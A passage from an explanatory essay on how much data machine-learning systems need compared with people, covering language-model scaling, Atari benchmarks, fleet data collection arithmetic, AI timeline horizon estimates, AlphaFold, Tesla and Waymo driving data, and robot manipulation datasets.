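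Patel replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has written about how the brain learns, extends the argument to deafblind people, and notes that vision probably makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. If the volume of sensory data made people efficient learners, those born blind should be far behind, and they are not. This is good evidence against the amount of data as an explanation, but weaker evidence against sensory experience in general, because a blind child can still handle objects, move around a room and find out what happens when a cup falls. A complete comparison would also have to count the images and video that many frontier models train on.

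### Whether brains are simply bigger

The brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is at least 20 times larger than Patel's frontier model, and larger models learn more from each token. Patel answers that, under the scaling law, extra size can replace only a limited amount of data. Estimates of the largest possible reduction in data range from about 3-fold to 14-fold for models trained at the best split between size and data, and up to about 165-fold for a small model trained on unusually large amounts of text. Even a 165-fold reduction leaves most of a 50,000-fold gap unexplained.

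Network size may matter more in driving, where the network has to run on a computer inside the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each if it held nothing else. The brain has over 3,000 times as many synapses, though most of the brain isn't needed for driving and nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. A developer who can't enlarge the network has to compensate with more data, so the amount of data a driving system needs depends partly on its hardware.

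Commenters on Patel's site, Dwarkesh, questioned whether loss is the right measure. People would do worse than language models at predicting the next token, so by that measure the models are the better learners. A modest fall in loss might also greatly improve a particular skill, including learning from a few examples. The scaling law predicts only average loss, so it can't rule this out, but there is little evidence for it so far.

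Experiments with human-sized datasets suggest that making models larger does not help much by itself. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words, with ten passes over the text. Scores on the BabyLM grammar test levelled off early as the models grew. On 10 million words, the largest models became worse at the test while their training loss kept falling, a sign of overfitting. On a test of knowledge about concepts, such as which properties an animal has, larger models continued to do better at 50 and 100 million words. The researchers suggest that this test depends more on memorised facts. The best size also depends on the training method, since Kim and colleagues prevented this kind of overfitting with much stronger weight decay.

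Gülbahar and colleagues then increased the computation per word without adding many parameters, by passing each word through the same block of the network several times. With 10 million words, a model that used its block 16 times averaged 46.2 on three tests, against 45.1 for the best ordinary model. Further repeats made the model slightly worse. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain, with an 18-billion-parameter ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matching an ordinary model trained on a billion. This result is self-reported, and a factor of ten is still small compared with the gap Patel describes.

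### Learning from a prompt

A trained model can also learn without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. If a user pastes in the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool, a frontier model can often use the tool correctly straight away. By this measure, models' data needs look much more like people's. One commenter on Dwarkesh suggested that models may even need less text than people to pick up a new language this way. On this view, pretraining corresponds to childhood, and a teenager's 20 hours of driving should be compared with the extra data a trained model needs to learn one more skill.

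A model needs a lot of pretraining before it can learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's collections could not do so reliably. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanisms appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for a whole childhood. What a model learns in context also lasts only while the text remains in its prompt. To give it a lasting skill, developers usually have to train its weights, and Patel's hundreds of experts are needed for that training.

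To allow for the teenager's head start, Byrnes imagines giving any existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in simulators, videos and books, then 30 hours of practice in a real car. He argues that none would become a competent driver this way. If one could, companies would have used it, since it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

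A network able to learn like this might be too large for a car's computer or too expensive to train, and nobody has run the full experiment. Still, his version removes the most obvious unfairness from the driving comparison, and no machine has yet matched the teenager under those conditions.

### Practice in imagination

People may also get more from each experience by rehearsing it. If the brain replays past events or imagines possible ones, an hour of driving could provide more than an hour of practice. Machines can do something similar, and the clearest measurements of this come from Atari video games.

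The usual test, Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, roughly two hours of play per game. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average person. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to exceed the human level on both the mean and the median after two hours of play. Its mean score was 1.90 and its median 1.16, and it beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. EfficientZero learns a model of the game that predicts what will follow from each move, and uses it to plan and to learn more from old play.

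*EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports a mean of 2.43 for an improved version, but that figure is misleading because a few very high scores raise it. The improved version still lost to people in 11 games, mostly those that require long exploration with few rewards. In one of them, Private Eye, it scored about 100 points against roughly 70,000 for a person.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) avoided this problem by averaging only the middle half of the scores. BBF, a strong program that had a mean of 2.25 in the EfficientZero V2 comparison, scored 0.84 on this measure. Part of the difference arose because BBF ran with a quarter of its best number of learning updates. Combining five copies raised the score to 0.96 but took about eight times the computation. A single network about as large as all five together scored 0.72. So the claim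 that programs surpass people after two hours depends on which average one uses.

The choice of games matters too, because the 26 exclude those that need advanced exploration or memory. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a program that beat the human benchmark in all 57 games in the full collection, but the program needed 390 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 75 days of continuous play, or about 900 times the two-hour allowance.

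Byrnes disputes the two-hour figure because he counts replayed and imagined practice as practice. An early Atari program made one learning update for every four actions, according to Feigenbaum and colleagues. At its best setting, BBF makes eight updates per action, or 32 times as many from the same play. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, he argues, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. He adds that a person going over yesterday's events pays little attention to today's, so rehearsal replaces new experience instead of adding to it. His argument would be weaker if the brain rehearsed unconsciously and much faster than real time, but he finds that implausible.

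His objection matters more for comparing how brains and programs learn than for deciding what a developer can afford. If real samples are expensive, as they are with robots, a program that practises mostly in its own model saves money however many hours of simulated practice it uses. BabyLM's organisers have taken a position close to Byrnes's. Since 2025 they have limited total exposure, including repeats, as well as the size of the collection. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the 2026 rules allow ten passes over the largest permitted collection. Charpentier and colleagues justify the limit partly by noting that children do not hear everything dozens or hundreds of times.

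Machines need far more data than people to learn most skills, but the size of the gap varies. A frontier model takes in at least 50,000 times as many words as a person, and a program playing a simple game needed about 1,000 times as many actions. But in about half of the 26 Atari games, two hours of real play are enough for a program to beat the human score.

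## When cheap collection makes up for inefficient learning

A system that needs a thousand times as many samples as a person can still learn quickly if a thousand copies of it collect samples at once. This works only if the samples exist and their results come back promptly. The formulas below use invented numbers to illustrate when parallel collection is enough. Some letters have new meanings here. N, for example, now counts samples instead of parameters.

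### Time and money

Suppose a skill takes N informative samples to learn. All copies of the system together collect r samples a day, and a share u of them is informative. Collection then takes

N/(r·u) days

Learning may also take several rounds, in each of which the system acts, receives scores and gets an update. If k rounds must happen in sequence, each with a feedback delay of d days, learning takes at least k·d days. Extra copies of the system raise r, which shortens collection, but they don't change k·d. The total time is therefore at least the longer of the collection time and k·d.

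If each sample costs c, the data cost N·c/u, because the developer also pays for the uninformative samples. The developer pays this once and can spread the cost over every later use.

The table applies this to two imaginary systems. One suggests code to programmers, who keep or delete each suggestion within minutes. The other decides when to water fields and gets its results at the harvest a year later.

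| | Code-completion tool | Irrigation program |
|---|---|---|
| Informative samples needed (N) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Samples collected (r) | 10 million a day | 100,000 a year |
| Informative share (u) | 1% | 10% |
| Collection time, N/(r·u) | 10 days | 1 year |
| Rounds times delay, k·d | 10 × 10 minutes = 100 minutes | 10 × 1 year = 10 years |
| Cost per sample (c) | $0.001 | $50 |
| Total data cost, N·c/u | $100,000 | $5 million |
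| Later uses | 1 billion suggestions | 1 million fields watered for a season |
| Data cost per use | $0.0001 | $5 |

The code tool learns as fast as its users produce samples. Twice as many programmers would cut collection time from ten days to five. The feedback delay would start to matter only with 144 times as many programmers, when collection would take 100 minutes, as long as the delay itself. By then, retraining and testing the tool would probably take longer than either.

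The irrigation program collects enough samples in a single season but still needs ten years. A tenth as many fields would work just as well, because 10,000 fields would supply 1,000 informative samples a season and the full 10,000 over the decade. A million fields would not shorten the program. The data are affordable in both cases, so the irrigation program is limited by how long it has to wait.

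A large fleet can sometimes reduce the number of rounds. Suppose the program has to find the smallest amount of water that keeps a crop healthy, to within about a thousandth of the plausible range. Testing one amount per season halves the remaining range, so the search takes ten seasons. Testing 31 amounts at once divides the range into 32 parts, so the search takes two seasons, and testing 1,023 at once takes one. This only works if the developer can list the options in advance. In an orchard, this year's pruning determines which branches can be pruned next year. Testing every combination of ten successive choices, with ten options each, would take ten billion orchards, far more than exist.

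Old records can also remove the need to wait. Forty years of harvest data already contain the results, but only for the ways farmers actually watered their fields.

The share of samples that are informative, u, usually falls as a system improves. If the system learns mainly from its mistakes, u is roughly its error rate. A system that is right 99% of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time takes a million tasks to make that many. A fleet of constant size therefore supplies useful samples more slowly as the system improves.

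### Pooled experience

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler expected developers to gather the experience of many copies of a system, train on it centrally and send the improved software back to every copy. He objected that discussions of advanced AI since Turing had assumed that machines would learn as individuals, like people. Doubling the number of copies then halves both the time needed to gain a given amount of experience and each copy's share of the training cost. Central training also lets the developer test an update before releasing it. His main example was Tesla, which at the time was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware.

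People can share experience only in a limited way, and Drexler estimates that learning elementary mathematics takes millions of person-years every year. Learning from others also leaves people less time to gain experience of their own, whereas a program can keep working while a data centre uses its records for training.

Pooling also reduces how much help each owner has to give. If every copy of an assistant learns from each answer, any one owner is rarely asked, whereas an assistant that had to ask its owner about every unfamiliar situation would be intolerable.

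Drexler applies the same reasoning to errors. If the developer promptly corrects the cause of each new error, only the first copy encounters it, so in a fleet of *m* copies, each copy's chance of encountering it is at most 1/*m*. Correcting errors that promptly is hard with a large fleet. Suppose a million copies would each encounter a certain error once every thousand days on average. The fleet then encounters it a thousand times a day. If the developer takes a week to release a correction, the error will have affected about 7,000 copies, or 0.7% of the fleet, instead of one in a million. If each copy encounters the error *λ* times per day and the correction takes *d* days, the affected share is about 1/*m* + *λd* as long as errors are rare, so a larger fleet reduces only the first term.

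Drexler's proportional gain in speed also requires the copies to have different experiences. A thousand copies that handle the same few requests will collect samples a thousand times faster than one copy would, but most of the samples will be duplicates.

### Spreading the cost

Patel's argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is about the cost of training. Suppose that training a person for a job costs $50,000 and the person then does 10,000 tasks, so training adds $5 to the cost of each task. A program that costs 10,000 times as much to train, or $500 million, breaks even with the person at 100 million tasks. If it does ten billion tasks, training adds only 5 cents to each. A person can't spread the cost so widely because they can work on only one project at a time.

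Patel takes AI companies' revenue growth as a sign that training models for common tasks is enormously valuable, even if the models need more examples than people do to learn them. The revenue shows that customers want the systems, but not how much of the value comes from tasks the developers specifically trained for, or whether the income covers the cost of training.

The argument applies more strongly to a job the more that job consists of common tasks. Patel gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples of work predictable enough to automate long before modern AI. He thinks software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than it is now. According to Patel, AI companies plan to deal with such jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.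 He leaves open whether systems that learn inefficiently can do that research.

### Rare, private and changing tasks

Rare tasks provide few samples and few later uses. If people use the $500 million program only a million times, training adds $500 to the cost of each use. For some tasks the supply of samples is also fixed. Tucker and colleagues give the example of ancient languages, which survive in a limited number of text fragments. If learning a language takes more fragments than survive, more copies and more money won't help, and the developer needs a method that learns from fewer. For other tasks the samples could exist, but nobody records them in a standard format, as with expert judgements on difficult diagnoses.

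A developer with many users may still be short of data if their records are private and can't be pooled. Suppose a thousand law firms use the same system, but each allows its files to train only its own copy. If the firms have equal shares of the data, each copy learns from a thousandth of the samples, and a skill that would take ten days to learn from everyone's records takes about 27 years.

When a task changes, old samples lose their value. If a share *s* of the useful samples goes out of date each day, the collection stops growing once daily losses equal daily gains, which happens at r·u/*s* samples. A system that gains 1,000 informative samples a day and loses 1% of its stock can never have more than 100,000. If the skill takes 200,000, waiting longer won't help, but doubling the fleet raises the limit to 200,000. A long feedback delay makes the problem much worse, because at a loss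 of 1% a day, 97% of samples would be out of date by the time a score arrived a year later.

### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought slow feedback into AI forecasting with a 2020 report, which she announced in *Draft report on AI timelines*. She wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that could transform the economy. Feedback on an action is immediate in some tasks and much later in others, so she introduced a measure called effective horizon length. This is the average amount of data a model has to process before one can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, which count the model's experience instead of clock time.

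Next-word prediction has a horizon of about a second because the text supplies the correct answer for every token. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes a definition in which horizons are longer when consequences take time to appear, when scores are sparse or noisy, or when important situations are rare. In the accounting above, late consequences raise d, noise raises N, and rare situations lower u.

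The report approximated the computation needed for training as

C = F·H·K·P^α

where P is the number of parameters, K·P^α is the number of samples a model of that size needs, H is the horizon in subjective seconds, and F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A horizon of an hour therefore makes training 3,600 times as expensive as a horizon of a second, and a horizon of a year makes it about 32 million times as expensive. Cotra originally put α at about 0.8. In a comment under her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she noted that the work of Hoffmann and colleagues implied a value of 1. A model ten times larger then needs ten times as many samples, instead of about six times as many.

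A long horizon differs from a long delay. A fast simulator might finish an hour-long game in a second, but the model still has to do an hour's worth of computation. The irrigation program does hardly any computation while the crop grows, so its training could use little computation and still take ten years. A forecast based only on computation would leave out that wait.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the idea that easily collected data can make up for inefficient learning to explain why models have been weaker at long tasks than at short ones. Developers trained them mostly on quick tasks, since no company can have a model practise founding a business a billion times a day. The group points out that even a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play. A million copies playing day and night at normal speed would finish them in 14 months, but the group's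 other objection, that a billion different video games do not exist, is harder to overcome.

Later work has questioned whether the amount of training needed rises in proportion to the horizon. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) describes a study of reinforcement learning in several simple video games, the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task built from images of handwritten digits. In the toy task, the researchers could change the horizon, meaning how far ahead the program had to take rewards into account. The number of samples it needed did not grow in proportion to the horizon, because part of the requirement came from the difficulty of the task itself and stayed the same at every horizon. If this holds for larger tasks, multiplying the whole sample requirement by the horizon overstates the number of samples needed. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from one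 toy task whose rewards were not sparse, while rewards in long projects often are.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests giving each stage of training its own horizon. Pretraining has a horizon of one token, while later training on human feedback arguably has a longer one. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens and then on a million tasks that each run to 10,000 tokens before a score arrives. The tasks add 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the total. Applying the 10,000-token horizon to all of the training would make the estimate about 10,000 times larger. The proposal was untested, but it resembles how developers now train language models. It also makes learning long tasks look much more feasible if pretraining supplies most of the skill.

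A long task can also have a short horizon if the work can be checked along the way. A large programming project may take a person months, but automated tests can show within minutes whether each part works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems are much stronger on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, they will succeed half the time on such tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks need few new ideas. It forecasts 90% reliability only for tasks that would take a person hours or days. The feedback delay that matters for training is the time to the next trustworthy check, which can be far shorter than the whole task.

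Many long projects offer no such checks. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, cautions that all the tasks in its test collection are self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. None of its tasks involves interacting with a person. Success on them is therefore weak evidence of how a system would learn to manage a project whose outcome depends on other people's decisions.

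Two later forecasting models, Tom Davidson's and one from Epoch, used the method for estimating training requirements in Cotra's framework, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). One reader of the draft argued that the framework also suits people who expect data to be the bottleneck, since they can replace the expected trend in computing efficiency with a trend in data collection.

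*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains why the central forecast in Cotra's Bio Anchors report, around 2050, now seems too late. It attributes this mainly to the estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how fast better methods reduce the computation needed. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, but later data suggested about 200%. According to the post, horizons of seconds and of years are both unlikely, but the choice of horizon hardly affected the forecast because the extremes cancelled out around a middle value of hours to days.

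That is true of the average, but the horizon itself can matter a lot. The post estimates that effective computation, which combines more hardware with better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra expected 3.6-fold. Going from a one-second to a one-year horizon would take about seven years of growth at the faster rate and more than thirteen at the slower one. Going from an hour to a day would take between one and three years, depending on the rate. The post also judges Cotra's horizons partly by the length of tasks that models can complete, which is a different quantity because a model may complete a day-long task using skills it learned from much shorter ones.

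### Protein structures

Slow, expensive data collection matters less to a developer when other people have already done it, as happened with proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory often means growing a crystal of the protein, recording how it scatters X-rays and working out where the atoms are. This can take months or years for a single protein.

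The Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the protein structures they work out, opened in 1971 with seven structures. By 2020 it held about 170,000, and DeepMind used them to train AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The American organisation that helps run the archive has estimated that redoing one structure would cost about $100,000 on average. Redoing all of them would therefore cost about $17 billion, but DeepMind could download them for free.

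AlphaFold could also learn without waiting for feedback from new experiments, because the archive already contained the measured structures. People had produced these for their own purposes, as they had the translations that Halevy and colleagues described. DeepMind added data that was easier to collect, including large databases of protein sequences whose shapes nobody had measured. It also had an early version of AlphaFold predict about 350,000 more structures and trained the final version on the most confident predictions.

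By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for over 200 million proteins. $17 billion spread across all of them comes to about $85 each. Predictions are less reliable than measurements, particularly for flexible parts of a protein, and nobody will use most of the 200 million. Even so, samples at $100,000 each were a good investment because one trained system could reuse what it learned from them so many times. In a field without such an archive, a developer would first have to pay for the measurements and wait for laboratories to make them.

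## Collecting data from roads and robots

Developers of self-driving cars and robots had to record new data in the physical world, because neither field began with an archive like the Protein Data Bank. Driving data was easier to collect because people already drive every day, and a company that sells cars or employs drivers can record what those drivers see and do. Hardly anyone operated general-purpose robot arms, so there were no comparable records of robots folding clothes or packing boxes.

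### From a surprising event to a new release

Suppose a car running self-driving software comes up behind a van with a picture of a stop sign on its back. The software brakes, and the driver presses the accelerator to override it. The car keeps recent sensor data in memory, and the override prompts it to save a clip of perhaps half a minute, which it later uploads. Hard braking can also trigger a recording. When a person is driving, the car can run the software in the background and save a clip if the software and the driver disagree.

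The developer then labels the clip. Some labels can be generated automatically, because the rest of the clip shows what everyone on the road did next, but a person or a larger program has to mark the stop sign as a picture rather than a real sign. One clip is too little to learn from, so the developer searches for similar ones and can instruct the fleet to save more. After retraining the model on these clips, the developer tests the new version in simulation, then releases it to a few cars and later to the rest.

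Simulation is necessary because a recording can't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. In a simulated version of the scene, the new software controls the car while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements or react to it. The developer also has to interpret takeovers with care, since a driver may take over out of impatience even when the software is doing nothing wrong.

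### Why most miles teach little

In May 2026, Tesla's customers drove about 28.8 million miles a day with its Full Self-Driving software on, according to company figures in Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026). At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 960,000 hours of driving a day. Watching all of it at normal speed would take 120,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

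Most footage from cars would not be worth watching, because cars spend much of their time going straight in ordinary traffic, which the software already handles. The informative share is therefore small, and it falls as the software improves. A large fleet is useful mainly because it encounters more unusual events, and its developer benefits only if the triggers that select footage catch them.

### How driving models improve with data

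In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, improve as predictably as language models do. To keep the data quality high, they used only driving by Waymo's safety drivers, not by software. The dataset covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, a distance Tesla's fleet drives in under five hours.

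The models received five seconds of data on the road layout, traffic lights and movements of nearby road users, then predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers divided movement into small steps that work like tokens, so training resembled next-word prediction. They took a new example every 1.5 seconds within each 30-second clip, which gave 541 million examples. Neighbouring examples share more than 14 of their 16 seconds, so the dataset contains much less independent information than 541 million non-overlapping examples would.

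Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven computing budgets. Loss fell roughly as a power law as the computing budget, C, grew. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

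For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it trained on far more data relative to its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most of the recorded driving is routine, and a model has to process a lot of it to learn less common situations. A smaller model also suits the limited computers in cars.

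Better predictions don't guarantee better driving, since a small error can put the car in a position no human driver in the dataset was ever in. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore had the models drive in 30-second simulated scenes, choosing an action ten times a second. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training computation increased.

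This is encouraging for developers with more data, but the result has limits. Larger budgets went to both bigger models and more examples, so the improvement can't all be due to data. The test counted differences from human driving as failures even when the model's choice was safe. The loss curve also flattened at the largest budgets, which the researchers think may be due to the limited dataset, its overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene. They caution that their budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a law for driving performance.

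A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of data alone. It used 30,000 hours of driving from 23 kinds of scenario and also found a power law. Increasing the share of rare scenarios improved performance significantly, which supports the view that a fleet's coverage matters more than its mileage.

Driving models can also learn from recordings of other vehicles. When Baniodeh and colleagues left the Waymo car's own movements out of training, the models could still predict them reasonably well. Ten miles of observing other vehicles were worth as much for training as two to three miles of the car's own recorded driving. Any company with cameras on the road would then have a cheap source of data, although in this study the observations came from the same Waymo cars whose movements were being predicted, often on the same streets.

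### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Developers of driverless cars need miles of driving for testing as well as training. In *Driving to safety*, RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. At the time, American driving caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

By the same arithmetic as for rare events in a dataset, driverless cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet that covers that distance without one is therefore probably at least as safe as people. If one death occurs, the fleet must cover about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, because the relative error of a count at 95% confidence is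 roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of 2016 would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive these distances, so test driving alone could not show that cars were safe before their release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety objects that nobody would put a car on the road without other evidence that it was safe. The useful question is how much the miles add to that evidence. The contributor agrees that strong claims are hard to prove. New software makes them harder to prove, since miles driven by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

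Waymo has now reached the lower end of these distances. Its September 2026 analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June, about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) reported through March. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

The two percentages are based on very different amounts of evidence. Waymo estimates that it avoided 841 injury crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. That difference is far too large to be chance. Serious crashes are much rarer. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it prevented one about every eight days while driving 4 million miles a week. At that rate, over 270 million miles, human drivers would have had roughly 60 serious crashes and Waymo about three.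 With so few crashes, the real reduction could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. Human drivers at the 2016 national rate would have caused only about three deaths, so even zero deaths would barely meet the minimum.

These are Waymo's own figures, but outsiders have checked parts of the work. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal safety authorities. Analysts also pointed to two limitations. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results don't show how they would do on unmapped country roads. Catastrophic crashes are also too rare to measure well.

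### Whether the larger fleet progressed faster

Waymo runs a comparatively small fleet that carries lidar (a laser scanner), radar and cameras, while Tesla sells cars with cameras to the public and lets owners use its software under their own supervision. According to Briefly's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles*, supervised driving grew from 6 million miles in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025. *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), published by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, puts the total at 14 billion by 27 August 2026. As of September, Tesla had covered about a million miles without a human supervisor, according to Basenor's *Tesla AI VP Ashok Elluswamy* (2026).

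| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles supervised by customers | None | About 14 billion |
| Miles without a human supervisor | Over 270 million | About 1 million |
| Where the public can use it | More than 10 American cities, without a driver | Most roads, with a supervising driver; a few cities as a robotaxi |
| Company's safety figure | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas | One major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, against 660,000 for the average American driver |

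Tesla has about 50 times as many miles of experience as Waymo, which has about 270 times as many miles without a supervisor. Electrek reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of data, after earlier suggesting 6 billion. Tesla's fleet had passed 10 billion miles by May, but Musk then expected to release unsupervised driving to customers no earlier than the last quarter of the year, according to Particle News' *Tesla's FSD Supervised Fleet Tops 10 Billion Miles, Hitting Musk's Data Target*.

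Tesla's figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles is weak evidence of how safely the software would drive alone, because a person was ready to correct it. Critics also point out that Tesla counts crashes differently from the national statistics and that its customers use the software more on motorways, which are safer. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000. The two rates aren't comparable because they cover different sets of crashes, but the robotaxi record is a reason not to treat the supervised figure as a forecast.

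Tesla's larger stream of data has not produced driverless service sooner than Waymo's smaller one, but this doesn't show that the data were useless, because the companies also differed in other ways. Tesla is trying to build a car that can drive almost anywhere with cheap sensors, while Waymo opened service in one mapped area at a time. Waymo also had remote staff to help cars in unfamiliar situations, and it could use lidar to measure distances that Tesla's software has to infer from images. No one has compared larger and smaller streams of data using the same sensors on the same roads.

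Scaling laws suggest that Tesla's 50-fold lead over Waymo in miles might not be decisive. If avoidable error fell with driving data as it does in the formulas for language models, 50 times as much data would reduce it by a factor of three or four. Better sensors or a smaller service area could plausibly make up for that difference. Tesla's advantage should be greatest in rare situations. An event that happens once in a billion miles has probably occurred about 14 times in Tesla's fleet and not at all in Waymo's, so Waymo has to stage or simulate it.

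### The 100,000-year gap

Robot manipulation, the use of arms and hands to move objects, began with far less data than driving. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) gave the best-known estimate of the shortage. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in just under a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset of equal size would take about 100,000 years.

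The conclusion depends on the collection rate staying the same, and that rate has already changed. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claimed that the start-up was collecting 10,000 hours of recordings a week. That is about 59 years of recordings per calendar year, which would shorten the wait to 1,700 years. If the rate then doubled every year, the wait would be about 11 years. The comparison also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and nobody knows whether it does.

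The gap of a hundred thousand years, or 877 million hours, looks less impossible to close when converted into money. According to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*, a robot under human control yields about three hours of demonstrations a day. If its operator is paid $25 an hour for an eight-hour shift, each recorded hour costs about $67 in wages. Collecting all the data would then cost about $58 billion and occupy 800,000 robots for a year. The wage is invented and the total leaves out the cost of the robots, but the estimate shows that the obstacle is expense and organisation as much as time. The recordings would also have to be varied, because no amount of repetitive data would close the gap.

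### Where robot data come from

Companies have tried several ways to get recordings more cheaply. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*, based on 2026 interviews with dozens of people in the industry, describes a start-up that offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could film its cleaners and sell the recordings. The largest collection whose owner has published its size seems to be the half a million hours reported in Generalist AI's *GEN-1*.

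| Source | Example of scale | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| People controlling robots remotely (teleoperation) | 3,500 hours in the largest open dataset | Slow, and needs a robot for every operator |
| Wearable devices and hand-held grippers | 500,000 hours, self-reported by Generalist AI | A person's body differs from a robot's |
| Internet video | 35,000 years on YouTube | Exact movements and forces are missing |
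| Simulation | 5,704 hours in a project at the Allen Institute for AI | Friction and contact are hard to model |
| Robots at work | 22 years, or about 190,000 hours, from Ambi's sorting machines | The robots must already be useful |

Teleoperation gives the most direct data, because the recording contains the robot's camera images and the exact movement of every motor. Hand-held devices collect data without a robot. In one design from Stanford and Columbia, a person does the task with a gripper shaped like the robot's while a camera on the wrist films it, and software then works out how the gripper moved. *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) found that programs trained only on such recordings did 88.1% as well on average as programs trained on robot demonstrations. Training on both gave better results than training on robot demonstrations alone. The tests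 were done in simulation, so they leave out some of the difficulties of handling real objects.

Ordinary video is far more plentiful but lacks these measurements. Goldberg points out that recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat image is still unsolved. Human video also seems to help a robot model only after the model has trained on a wide enough range of robot data.

Simulation works well for walking. Understanding AI describes how the company Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid robot attempt to walk millions of times, completing years of simulated practice in a few hours. Figure then transferred the result to the real robot. Manipulation is harder to simulate because tiny errors matter. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Many common simulators also violate basic physics such as the conservation of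 energy, according to *Real2Render2Real* (2025).

A simulated robot also needs some early success to learn from. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot failed to learn to hammer a nail when researchers rewarded only the finished task. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up the hammer, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and used better technique. A small amount of human data can therefore make simulated practice much more productive.

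### Whether robot models follow a scaling law

Generalist AI claims that they do. For its GEN-0 model, the company had collected 270,000 hours of manipulation in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. It trained versions of the model on different portions of this data, then gave each version further training on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. The error in predicting the next action fell on all 16 as the amount of earlier data grew. The company fitted the formula

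L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

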